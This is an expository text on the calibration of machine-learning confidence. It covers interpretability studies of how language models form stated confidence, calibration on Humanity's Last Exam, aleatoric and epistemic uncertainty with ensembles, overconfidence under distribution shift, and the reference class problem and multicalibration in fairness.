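A language model passes each token through a series of layers, about 60 in Gemma 3 27B, and computes a list of activations for every token at every layer. Their argument relies on the fact that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In their prompt, a line break follows the answer, then come the instructions for rating confidence, and finally a colon after which the model writes its rating. The activations at the line break therefore can't be a response to the instructions, which come later.

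The researchers first used steering, which means finding a direction in the activations that distinguishes high from low confidence and adding a multiple of it while the model runs. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect, so the changes in confidence don't come from disturbing just any nearby token.

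In activation patching, researchers disrupt a model's activations and then restore some of them to see how much of the original behaviour returns. In this experiment, they replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break, at a single layer, brought back part of the confidence. In a separate test, replacing only the activations at the line break with an average partly disrupted the rating.

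To trace the route, they blocked some tokens from receiving information from others, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking information from the question and answer to the final colon changed the digit in about 10% of runs, no more than a control did. Blocking information from the line break to the colon changed it in about 21%. Blocking information from the answer to the line break changed it in about 20%, and this effect appeared at earlier layers. The order of the layers suggests that the model gathers information from the answer at the line break and then passes it to the colon.

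These effects are consistent but partial. When the researchers cut the direct route, most digits stayed the same. With the longer original prompt, cutting it had no effect, perhaps because information also travelled through the hundred or so tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues consider stored confidence the main mechanism in these settings but allow for others. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, in the reasoning model Magistral Small, and on maths and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral, replacing the activations at the line break did not have the expected effect, apparently because the model's long reasoning also contained the same information.

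They also tested whether the stated confidence simply repeats the token probabilities. Steering, patching and averaging activations at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, did not change the stated confidence. As noted earlier, activations at the line break explain 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while token probabilities explain only 10%. Together, these results are good evidence that the model computes something about its answer beyond the token probabilities.

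This further computation isn't necessarily a better guide to the truth. The 38% and the 10% measure how well one can predict the number the model writes, and that number may partly reflect habits of tone or a preference for familiar names. Token probability predicted whether the answer was right slightly better than stated confidence did.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar compared stated confidence with accuracy in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using four sets of questions. One prompt asked a model only to solve a problem. Another asked only how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to try. For both prompts, Miao and Ungar recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

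They then trained linear probes on these activations. One predicted the model's accuracy on a question, measured as the share of right answers in 50 attempts, and the other predicted its stated confidence. On new questions, the probes for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

The weights of a probe define a direction among the activations. To compare the two directions, $w_a$ for accuracy and $w_c$ for confidence, the researchers computed their cosine similarity:

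$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_a \cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state a faithful confidence but doesn't use it when writing the number.

That conclusion needs more support than the cosine can give. The probes read the activations $h$ as $w_a \cdot h$ and $w_c \cdot h$, and the covariance of these two readings is

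$$w_a^{\top}\,\Sigma\,w_c$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the covariances of the activations with each other. Suppose there are only two activations, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. One probe reads the first and the other reads the second. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are exactly orthogonal, but their readings have a correlation of 0.9. A small cosine is also unsurprising in itself. Two directions chosen at random among 4,000 activations typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size.

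Miao and Ungar recognise this problem and ran further tests. They found ten directions that help to predict stated confidence and ten that help to predict accuracy. The angles between the two sets were close to those between random sets. After they removed all ten accuracy directions from the activations, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. When they removed the confidence directions instead, a probe for accuracy kept 72% to 96%. These results are much stronger evidence than the cosine that the two quantities are separate.

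Although the two sets of directions are separate, their readings are weakly but clearly correlated. The researchers also searched for the combinations of directions, one from each set, whose readings were most strongly correlated. The correlation was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers and reached 0.40 at one. If accuracy and stated confidence were statistically independent, the confidence would be no better than guessing at telling problems a model can solve from those it can't.

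A third prompt asked the model for a confidence and a solution together. The researchers compared a new pair of directions, one for confidence and one for accuracy, each calculated by subtracting the average activations on low-scoring cases from those on high-scoring cases. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 with the confidence-only prompt but fell as low as −0.63 with the joint prompt, where the confidence direction pointed away from the accuracy direction. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the name may be misleading. Their joint prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, and they say that they used activations from the end of the prompt throughout. If they did so here too, the model hadn't yet done any reasoning that could contaminate its confidence.

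### Information that a model contains and information that it uses

The accuracy probe predicts a model's success from its activations, but the model itself may not make any such prediction. Suppose a model usually fails at number theory and usually succeeds at algebra. Its activations will surely distinguish the two subjects, because solving a problem requires information about its subject. A probe trained on the model's past results can use that distinction to predict accuracy well, even if no part of the model connects the subject with the model's chance of success.

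The probes of Kumaran and colleagues illustrate the difference. They could predict both confidence and correctness at tokens where steering did not change the rating.

Miao and Ungar showed that the confidence direction influences what the model writes. On maths problems, steering Mistral 7B along it lowered the average stated confidence from 65% to 23% or raised it to 99%. Steering vectors from the base models also worked on their post-trained versions, which suggests that post-training leaves at least part of this mechanism in place. They report no such test for the accuracy direction, so their only evidence that models "know" when they are likely to be wrong is that this direction predicts accuracy.

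They also built a system that connects the two signals. For each problem, a probe estimates the chance of success from the activations, and a program steers the stated confidence to match. This cut the ECE on maths problems from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. The resulting confidence uses information from inside the model, unlike one corrected by Platt scaling. But an outside program connects the signals, using labelled results to interpret the activations, so the system's success doesn't show that the model would connect them on its own.

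### Circuits that push confidence up

Zhao and colleagues searched post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion weights, for a circuit that makes the model's stated confidence too high. A circuit is a small set of components and connections responsible for a behaviour. The components they studied were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at one token.

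They first collected questions that a model had answered wrongly. For each question, they ran the model twice, once with its own answer in the conversation and once with the correct answer in its place, and asked for its confidence both times. They selected the cases where inserting the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. Their measure of confidence was the average logit of six numbers from 70 to 99 minus the average logit of six numbers from 0 to 30. They then estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference between the two runs.

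About 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, accounted for most of the preference for high numbers. Disabling them reduced this preference by 74% to 79%. The components that mattered were mainly in the middle and late layers, and within each model they were largely the same for three sets of questions.

A control experiment on Qwen shows what the circuit responds to. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answer with four kinds of text and measured how much the preference for high numbers fell:

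| Replacement for the model's own answer | Fall in the preference for high numbers |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 8.5 |
| The correct answer in other words | 8.2 |
| A different, plausible wrong answer | 7.7 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | 8.7 |

*Average fall, in logits, on PopQA questions that Qwen 2.5 3B had answered wrongly*

The correct answer and the unrelated phrase had almost the same effect, which suggests that the circuit raises confidence in whatever the model would have answered. If the circuit had checked whether the answer was true, the two effects should have been very different.

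This holds for the cases Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose, where the correct answer lowered confidence. When they repeated the search on cases where the correct answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were all different. The models may therefore contain other components that respond to correctness, and the researchers describe their circuit as only part of the system that produces confidence.

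Weakening the circuit by steering ten components away from overconfidence lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. But raising Llama's steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered its ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 while increasing its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, so its stated confidence most likely became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones even as its calibration improved.

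### How far the findings conflict

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as the product of sophisticated self-evaluation, while the other two studies describe it as largely unrelated to whether the model is right. Some of this disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Models | When the model rated itself | What the researchers compared the rating with |
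|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Mainly Gemma 3 27B | After answering | Token probabilities |
| Miao and Ungar | Three models of 7 to 8 billion weights | Before answering | Accuracy over 50 attempts |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two models of 3 billion weights | After answering | Ratings of substituted answers |

*Three studies of how language models produce a stated confidence*

A model that rates its confidence before answering has no answer to evaluate. Miao and Ungar found only a weak link between such ratings and accuracy, so their result can't refute a mechanism that gathers information from the answer's tokens. Finlay and colleagues point out that ratings made before and after answering estimate different things. The models also differ in size, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether their result holds for larger ones.

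A stated confidence that draws on more than token probability isn't necessarily more accurate. Gemma could store a detailed assessment of how well an answer fits a question, report it faithfully, and still be overconfident because the assessment favours familiar-sounding answers. The circuit that inflates confidence could be a later stage of the same process. Its components act at the last token before the rating, where Gemma reads out the stored assessment, and they could add the same push towards high numbers, whatever the assessment.

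Researchers disagree about what the stored signal means. Kumaran and colleagues interpret it as an evaluation of whether the answer fits the question, but their swaps show only that it transfers a level of confidence from one run to another. A record of how familiar the answer is would transfer confidence in the same way. The control by Zhao and colleagues supports the familiarity interpretation in small models, but Gemma's ratings put 71% of pairs in the right order, which suggests that its signal is at least somewhat related to correctness.

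Guo, Gu and colleagues examined their model before and after training with a logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token. Before training, the model moved towards high confidence digits in the last layers whether its answer was right or wrong. After training, it moved towards low digits for many of the wrong answers, while its activations elsewhere kept much the same structure. The researchers infer that the model already had a signal about its own correctness and learned to express it. But it could also have learned to build a new estimate from other information, such as the subject of the question. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing the activations that predict accuracy, both before and after training, and checking whether the stated confidence changes too.

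## Unfamiliar inputs and the two kinds of uncertainty

A model's stated confidence can accurately reflect its internal evidence and still mislead people on new kinds of cases. Calibration depends on both the model and the population of cases, so a model can be well calibrated on one population and badly calibrated on another. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) show this dependence by writing the calibration error as $\text{ece}_P(f)$, where $f$ is the model and $P$ is the distribution of cases.

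A model can stay calibrated when the population changes. Model A gives every patient a 0.3 probability of illness, while Model B gives 0.5 to a high-risk group and 0.1 to a low-risk group. Both are perfectly calibrated at a hospital where the groups are equally large. If a second hospital has 800 high-risk and 200 low-risk patients, with the same rate of illness in each group, then 420 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and A's 0.3 is 12 percentage points too low. B is still perfectly calibrated because its prediction for each group still matches that group's rate of illness. But if an epidemic raises the rate in the high-risk group to 70%, B's probabilities are wrong too. A model stays calibrated only if the cases that share a prediction keep the same frequency of illness, and checking this requires outcomes from the new population.

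### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a prominent test of language models on difficult cases, with 2,500 questions from more than a hundred subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium built the exam with nearly 1,000 contributors and describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

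The testers ask a model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and a second language model checks the answer against the official one. The scoring software then sorts the answers by stated confidence, divides them into groups of about 100, and computes

$$100 \times \sqrt{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{freq}(B_m) - \text{pred}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

$\text{freq}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in a group, and $\text{pred}(B_m)$ is the group's average stated confidence. This measure is like the expected calibration error (ECE), except that squaring gives large gaps more weight. Model C from the earlier example, which has an ECE of 12.5%, would score about 14.6.

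On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in November 2026, the most accurate model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39. The last column of the table shows 100 minus each model's accuracy, which is roughly the calibration error the model would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
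|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second most accurate model | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Most accurate model | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

*Accuracy and calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, with the last column calculated from the accuracy*

The last column matters because a model that always reports 100% confidence can lower its error just by answering more questions correctly. Much of the improvement since GPT-4o could therefore have happened even if every model had kept reporting 100% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an error of 51, hardly better than the 54 it would have had by always reporting 100%. The second most accurate model answered almost the same share of questions correctly but had an error of only 20. Its average confidence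 can't have been above about 67%, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy is never larger than this error. So a model can get half of these questions wrong without being extremely overconfident.

Scale Labs describes the high calibration errors of the first models it tested as strong evidence of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that invents every answer and states 0% confidence each time has an error of 0, while a model that is always right and states 0% has an error of 100.

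### The effect of choosing questions that models fail

A question was eligible for the exam only if several leading models failed it or, if it was multiple-choice, did no better than guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, and human reviewers then reduced them further. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design", but argue that models should still recognise their uncertainty on such questions.

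Selection of this kind can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 800 right. If we retest it on only the 200 it got wrong and it repeats its answers, its accuracy is zero but its confidence is still 80%.

The filter may affect a different model less, depending on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the models that contributors used. Suppose another model also gets 80% of the 1,000 questions right with 80% confidence. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it will answer about 160 of the 200 correctly and remain calibrated. If it gets half of them wrong, its confidence will be 30 points too high.

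It also depends on discrimination. For a model that is calibrated on the original questions and gives confidence $c$, the average confidence on the questions it fails is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c(1-c)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-c]}$$

If a calibrated model with 80% accuracy gives 0.8 to every question, its average confidence on the questions it gets wrong is also 0.8. But it could instead give 0.99 to three quarters of the questions and 0.23 to the rest, and its average confidence on its failures would be only about 0.26. An error as high as GPT-4o's 89 is therefore hard to attribute to selection alone, unless the model's confidence already barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

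Contributors couldn't have used models released after the exam as a filter. In the exam's published results, three of these newer models had calibration errors between 50 and 75, while five older ones had errors between 73 and 89. This comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the newer models were also mostly more accurate and their developers had access to the public questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found poorly calibrated stated confidence on MMLU too, whose questions nobody selected in this way, so the filter probably exaggerates a real problem.

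Selecting questions that models fail also tends to collect questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the exam. They confirmed 668 questions, corrected 1,143 and could not determine whether the other 689 were valid. On text-only questions whose wording or answer had been corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. On all the text-only questions, its calibration error fell from 45 to 36, so faulty questions accounted for about a fifth of the original error. The calibration errors of the other six models tested fell by 7 to 10 points.

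These corrections may make the models look slightly better than they are. Zhai and colleagues showed their reviewers answers from several leading models as supporting evidence, which could have biased the reviewers toward answers that models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions, and most of GPT-5.2's error remained after the corrections.

### Two predictions of 0.5

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. It also gives a probability of 0.5 that a certain Estonian village had a railway station in 1920, though nothing in its training data bears on that question. Watching more tosses wouldn't improve the prediction about the coin, but one old timetable could settle the question about the village.

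Researchers call the uncertainty about the coin aleatoric, from the Latin for a dice player, and the uncertainty about the village epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2024) gives a working definition in which epistemic uncertainty is whatever we could remove by collecting more data with the same features and labelling method, and aleatoric uncertainty is everything else.

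Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz illustrate the difference with a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. The classifier should have high aleatoric uncertainty about a photograph of a cow or camel that is too blurry to identify, and high epistemic uncertainty about a photograph of a screwdriver.

A probability of 0.5 doesn't show which kind of uncertainty the model has, and neither does checking its calibration. A model that gives 0.5 to every item in a mixture of coin tosses and yes-or-no questions about unfamiliar villages is calibrated on the mixture if half of them turn out "heads" or "yes". The difference may not matter for a single bet at fixed stakes, but it matters to someone deciding whether to gather more evidence first.

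### What an ensemble adds

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. The simplest way to build one is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. We then compare their predictions on a new case. Dietterich reasons that with enough data, all the networks should give similar answers, so strong disagreement suggests that there was too little data. This assumes that with unlimited data, every training run would lead to the same answer.

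To measure disagreement, we need entropy, which for a prediction $p$ over $K$ classes is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

It is 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction, about 0.47 bits for 90:10, and zero for certainty. Let $\bar{p}$ be the average of the predictions $p_1, \dots, p_L$ from $L$ networks. The disagreement is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

$$D = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} H(p_\ell)$$

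Three ensembles of two networks show how it works:

| Probabilities from the two networks | Average probability | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The average is 0.5 each time, so a user needs the separate predictions to tell the cases apart. Two networks that both give 0.5 agree about the coin, while networks that give 0.9 and 0.1 have learned different things from the same data. The 0.53 bits are usually interpreted as epistemic uncertainty and the remaining 0.47 as aleatoric.

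This formula is a special case of Dietterich's general method for measuring disagreement. He chooses a distance between probability distributions, finds the central prediction with the smallest average distance to the networks' predictions, and uses that average distance as the disagreement. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, the central prediction is $\bar{p}$ and the average distance is $D$.

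Bagging and dropout are two other ways to build an ensemble. In bagging, each network trains on a random sample of the training data, in which some cases appear several times and others not at all. Dropout needs only one network. The software runs it perhaps 50 times on the same input, randomly setting some of its connections to zero each time, and uses the spread of the 50 outputs in place of disagreement between networks. Dropout takes little computation to train but may underestimate epistemic uncertainty, according to Dietterich. Separate networks may overestimate it, because random differences in training can make them disagree even when there is plenty of data.

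More seriously, networks can agree because they share a mistake. If we trained ten networks on the photographs in which every wolf has snow behind it, all ten would probably label a husky in snow "wolf" with high confidence. Their disagreement would be close to zero, even though training on photographs of huskies in snow would have corrected the mistake. High disagreement is still a useful warning, but all we can conclude from low disagreement is that training this way on these data gives the same answer each time.

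Sampling many answers from one language model isn't a substitute for an ensemble, because the answers all come from the same network and their spread mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. If half of the answers are "yes" and half are "no", the outcome may be random, as with a coin toss, or the model may not know the answer, as with a question about an Estonian village.

### Is there a clean line between the two?

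Dietterich notes that researchers have long debated the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. His own definition shows why, because it holds the features and the labelling fixed, so what counts as aleatoric depends on what we have decided to measure. If a model predicts illness from age and weight alone, some aleatoric uncertainty will remain however many patients we add. A blood test might remove most of it. Even a coin toss would be largely predictable to someone who could measure the coin's speed and spin as it left the hand.

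Researchers also use the same word for different quantities. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz start from a factorization of the probability of a case with input $x$ and label $y$:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

They link aleatoric uncertainty to the first factor, the chance of each label for a given input, and epistemic uncertainty to the second factor, which is low when the input is unusual. But an unusual input can be easy to classify. A photograph of a cow painted bright blue would be rare in any collection, yet a good classifier might label it a cow with full confidence. The photograph's epistemic uncertainty would be high if the term refers to how unusual the input is, but low if it refers to how much the prediction would change with more data.

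The disagreement formula can also give a lower score when we are more ignorant in the everyday sense. Suppose we know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. In an ensemble that represents this knowledge, half the networks give heads a probability of 1 and half give it 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. Now suppose we know nothing about the coin, and the networks' predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average prediction is still 0.5, but the average entropy is about 0.72 bits, so the disagreement is only about 0.28 bits. The formula measures how much we would expect to learn about the next toss by finding out the coin's true bias. The first coin scores higher because knowing its bias would tell us the result of the toss.

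The distinction is still useful to a developer with a fixed set of measurements, because an ensemble gives her some evidence about whether collecting more cases would help. But the 0.53 and 0.47 bits do not measure two separate things in the world.

### Far from the training data

Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, shows how uncertainty ought to behave as inputs become less familiar. Dietterich gives the standard range around its prediction $\hat{y}$ for a new input $x$:

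$$\hat{y} \pm t\,\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{1 + x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x}$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}$ estimates the noise in the outcomes, $X$ contains the training inputs, and $t$ depends on the chosen level of certainty and the number of cases. The 1 under the root represents noise that remains however much data we collect. The other term grows as $x$ moves away from the training data. With one feature, no constant term and 100 training inputs that are all 1 or −1, this term is $x^2/100$. It makes the range 0.5% wider at $x = 1$ and more than twice as wide at $x = 20$. The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and stays the same.

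Many neural network classifiers do the opposite. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in 2019 for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

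Take any input $x$ and multiply it by a larger and larger number $\alpha$. After some point, the input stays in one region for good, where the logit for class $i$ is

$$z_i(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_i \cdot x) + b_i$$

The weights $v_i$ and the constant $b_i$ no longer change, so the gap between the highest logit and each of the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, the softmax confidence approaches 100%. For example, with two classes, constants of zero, and a gap of 1 at some distance, the confidence is 73% at that distance, 99.3% five times as far out, and 99.995% ten times as far out.

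The softmax score of the photograph mentioned earlier rose when researchers scaled up its pixel values, as this result would lead us to expect. Temperature scaling can't solve the problem, because it only divides the gap between logits by a fixed number. The gap still grows without limit, so the network still approaches certainty, but more slowly.

The theorem concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, though, and pixel values have a maximum, so it doesn't imply that a network will be confident about every unfamiliar photograph. Softmax confidence is often lower for unfamiliar images. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to language models, because their input is a series of tokens from a fixed list, and tokens can't be scaled up.

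An ensemble of ReLU networks partly protects against overconfidence far from the training data. Each network will be almost certain there, but they may be certain of different answers, in which case their disagreement is large. If they all favour the same class, their average will be as overconfident as any one of them.

One alternative is to measure how unusual an input is and treat that as separate information. Some methods compute the distance between a network's activations for the new input and its activations for familiar ones, a distance that can keep growing where the softmax confidence would approach 100%. The usual rule is then to reject any input whose score is above a cut-off and classify the rest as normal. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object that this rule treats an input just above the cut-off as certainly unfamiliar and one just below it as certainly familiar. Their own method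 replaces the cut-off with a probability:

1. Take a fresh set of labelled cases and give each a score for how unusual it is.
2. Relabel the 5% with the highest scores as "none of the above".
3. Learn a function that converts the score into an extra logit, choosing the one with the lowest logarithmic loss on the relabelled cases.
4. Apply the softmax to the ordinary logits and the extra one together.

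For the cow and camel classifier, the output for a blurry animal might be 0.4 for cow, 0.6 for camel and 0 for the extra class, while the output for a screwdriver might be 0.1, 0 and 0.9. A single list of probabilities then shows both kinds of uncertainty, and Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz report that this works better than a cut-off on several sets of photographs. But the relabelled 5% are in fact unusual cows and camels, so the method still relies on the score being high for things that are neither.

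### Tests under shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published a large comparison of such methods, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. Among other tests, they added noise, blur and other distortions to photographs at increasing strengths. Accuracy and calibration worsened with every method as the distortion increased. Good calibration on clean photographs was a poor guide to calibration on distorted ones. Temperature scaling worked well on clean or slightly distorted photographs but did worse than other methods as the distortion grew. Ensembles did best overall, and about five networks gave most of the benefit.

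That study used networks that are now old. Two years later, Minderer and colleagues found that calibration still declined under shift, but less in newer types of image classifier. We therefore can't use the 2019 results to predict how much calibration a current classifier will lose, but they are still a good reason to test it on the kind of images it will receive.

More recent studies tested language models on harder questions instead of distorted images. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained a model to state calibrated confidence, but its average confidence fell much less than its accuracy when the maths problems became harder. Results on Humanity's Last Exam vary between models. GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of 36 on the corrected version, where a model of the same accuracy that always claimed certainty would have scored about 57, so its stated confidence responded somewhat to the difficulty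 of the questions. Zhai and colleagues measured an error of 49 for Gemini 3 Pro, close to the roughly 52 it would have scored by always claiming certainty.

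## What a calibrated probability says about a single case

Even without distribution shift, a calibrated probability can be hard to apply to one person. Models A and B were both perfectly calibrated and still gave each patient different probabilities, but B was clearly more informative. Choosing between two models is harder when each uses information the other lacks.

Suppose the risk of an illness depends on two yes-or-no features, $a$ (say, high blood pressure) and $b$ (a family history of the illness). The features divide a population into four types of equal size. One model uses only $a$ and another uses only $b$.

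| Type | Share who fall ill | Model using only $a$ | Model using only $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $b$ only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| $a$ only | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Both features | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The $a$-model gives 0.3 to everyone without $a$, and 30% of them fall ill (the average of 0.1 and 0.5). It gives 0.6 to everyone with $a$, and 60% of them fall ill. The $b$-model's probabilities also match the rates in its two groups, 0.2 for people without $b$ and 0.7 for people with it. Yet Maria, who has only $b$, gets 0.3 from the $a$-model and 0.7 from the $b$-model.

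Neither number can be the illness rate for people of Maria's type. If 30% of them fell ill, the rate among people with both features would have to be 110% for the average among everyone with $b$ to be 70%. If 70% of them fell ill, the rate among people with neither feature would have to be −10%. So two calibrated models can both be wrong about the same type of person.

### The reference class problem

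The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of a single event, we must place it in a suitable class of events, and that different classes give different probabilities. He called this the problem of the reference class. Maria belongs to the classes of people without $a$ and people with $b$, and her two probabilities are the rates in these classes.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates two versions of the problem. The metaphysical version is the question of which number is Maria's true probability. He dissolves it by treating every probability as conditional. The probability of illness is 0.7 given $b$ and 0.3 given no $a$, and these don't conflict because there is no further unconditional probability that both should match. The epistemological version is the question of which of these numbers we should use when we reason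 about Maria, and he concedes that it remains.

We could use the narrowest class for which we have data, which gives 0.5 here, but Maria's age, job and vaccination history would narrow it further. If we take everything about her into account, she is the only member of her class, and its rate is 0 or 1, which we learn only once we see whether she falls ill. We therefore have to stop narrowing the class at some point, and the answer depends on where we stop. Ideally we would stop at a class whose rate stays the same however we divide it further. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) notes that nobody can find or verify such a class with finite data, because the condition covers every possible division.

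### Whether scores mean the same thing for everyone

The problem matters a great deal when risk scores affect how institutions treat people, as when a judge sees a defendant's estimated risk of reoffending. Many researchers want such scores to be calibrated within groups so that, for example, defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every racial group.

In a 2021 paper on fairness, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that if the predicted outcome occurred in 60% of people with a given score in one group and 80% in another, the score would be different evidence about the members of each. A judge would have to interpret it differently depending on a defendant's group, which seems to Hedden to amount to "treating individuals differently in virtue of their differing group membership". On this view, scores that are calibrated for each group mean the same thing whoever receives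 them. Others raise the practical worry that scores miscalibrated by race give judges an incentive to consider race when interpreting them.

Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration within groups can't deliver this. (She is not the Hu of Gopalan and Hu.) Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To say what a score means for a person, we need the probability of the outcome for that person, given the score.
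2. Everyone belongs to many groups, and among people with the same score, the outcome can be more common in some of these groups than in others.
3. The rate in a group therefore tells us what a person's score means only if that group is the right reference class for her.
4. So calibration within racial groups gives scores the same meaning for everyone only if race supplies the right reference class for every person scored.
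5. Nobody has argued that it does, and it very probably doesn't. If it did, learning a person's age or sex would never change our estimate once we had her score and race.

Hu illustrates this with eight equally large groups, defined by race, age and sex, in which everyone has a score of 8, meaning an 80% chance of the outcome. The scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. The outcome occurs in 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but in 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. The calibration results for race and age don't show which of these rates applies to Emily.

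Calibration within every group would remove the need to choose, but Hu argues that only a perfect predictor can achieve it. For any other predictor, we can group together the people it was wrong about, and it will be miscalibrated for that group. For example, suppose a model gives each of the four types in the first example its exact rate. It gives 0.5 to everyone with $b$ only, but those among them who later fall ill form a group with a rate of 100%.

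This step works only if any set of people counts as a group, including sets we can pick out only afterwards. If groups have to be defined by $a$ and $b$, the same model is calibrated in all of them, although it is far from perfect. But the view Hu opposes still fails, because people have many more features than any model uses.

A defender could say that a judge who sees only a score and a defendant's race has no other reference class to use. Hu answers that lacking the information to choose another doesn't make this one good. A defender could also say that the claim was only about groups, meaning that a randomly chosen woman and a randomly chosen man with the same score have the same expected risk. Hu agrees but thinks this offers little comfort to the person being scored, who is not an average member of any group.

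Hedden's position lies between these two. He is concerned with unfairness to individuals because they belong to a group, which is different from, say, marking someone down for poor eye contact in an interview. Hu objects that an algorithm usually combines many features and doesn't first classify someone as a woman and then treat her accordingly. A difference in rates therefore can't show by itself that a woman's score was inaccurate because of her sex. Hu grants that we can sometimes establish this from other facts, for example when a model fits a small minority badly because the majority's patterns dominate its training data.

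Hu's argument counts against the claim that calibration within a few groups determines what a score means for one person. The check is still useful. Someone who learns that scores of 8 are miscalibrated by sex has a reason to put Emily's probability closer to 67.5% than 80%, and Hu allows this diagnostic use of calibration.

### Calibration in many groups at once

If calibration within a few groups isn't enough, we can require multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and others introduced in 2018. A multicalibrated model is calibrated within every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap.

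In the two-feature example, neither model meets this demand for the groups with $a$, without $a$, with $b$ and without $b$. Among people with $b$, the rate is 50% where the $a$-model gives 0.3 and 90% where it gives 0.6. The only model based on these two features that is calibrated within all four groups gives every type its exact rate. Any two types differ in at least one feature, so if a model gave them the same number, the error would show up in a group that includes one type but not the other.

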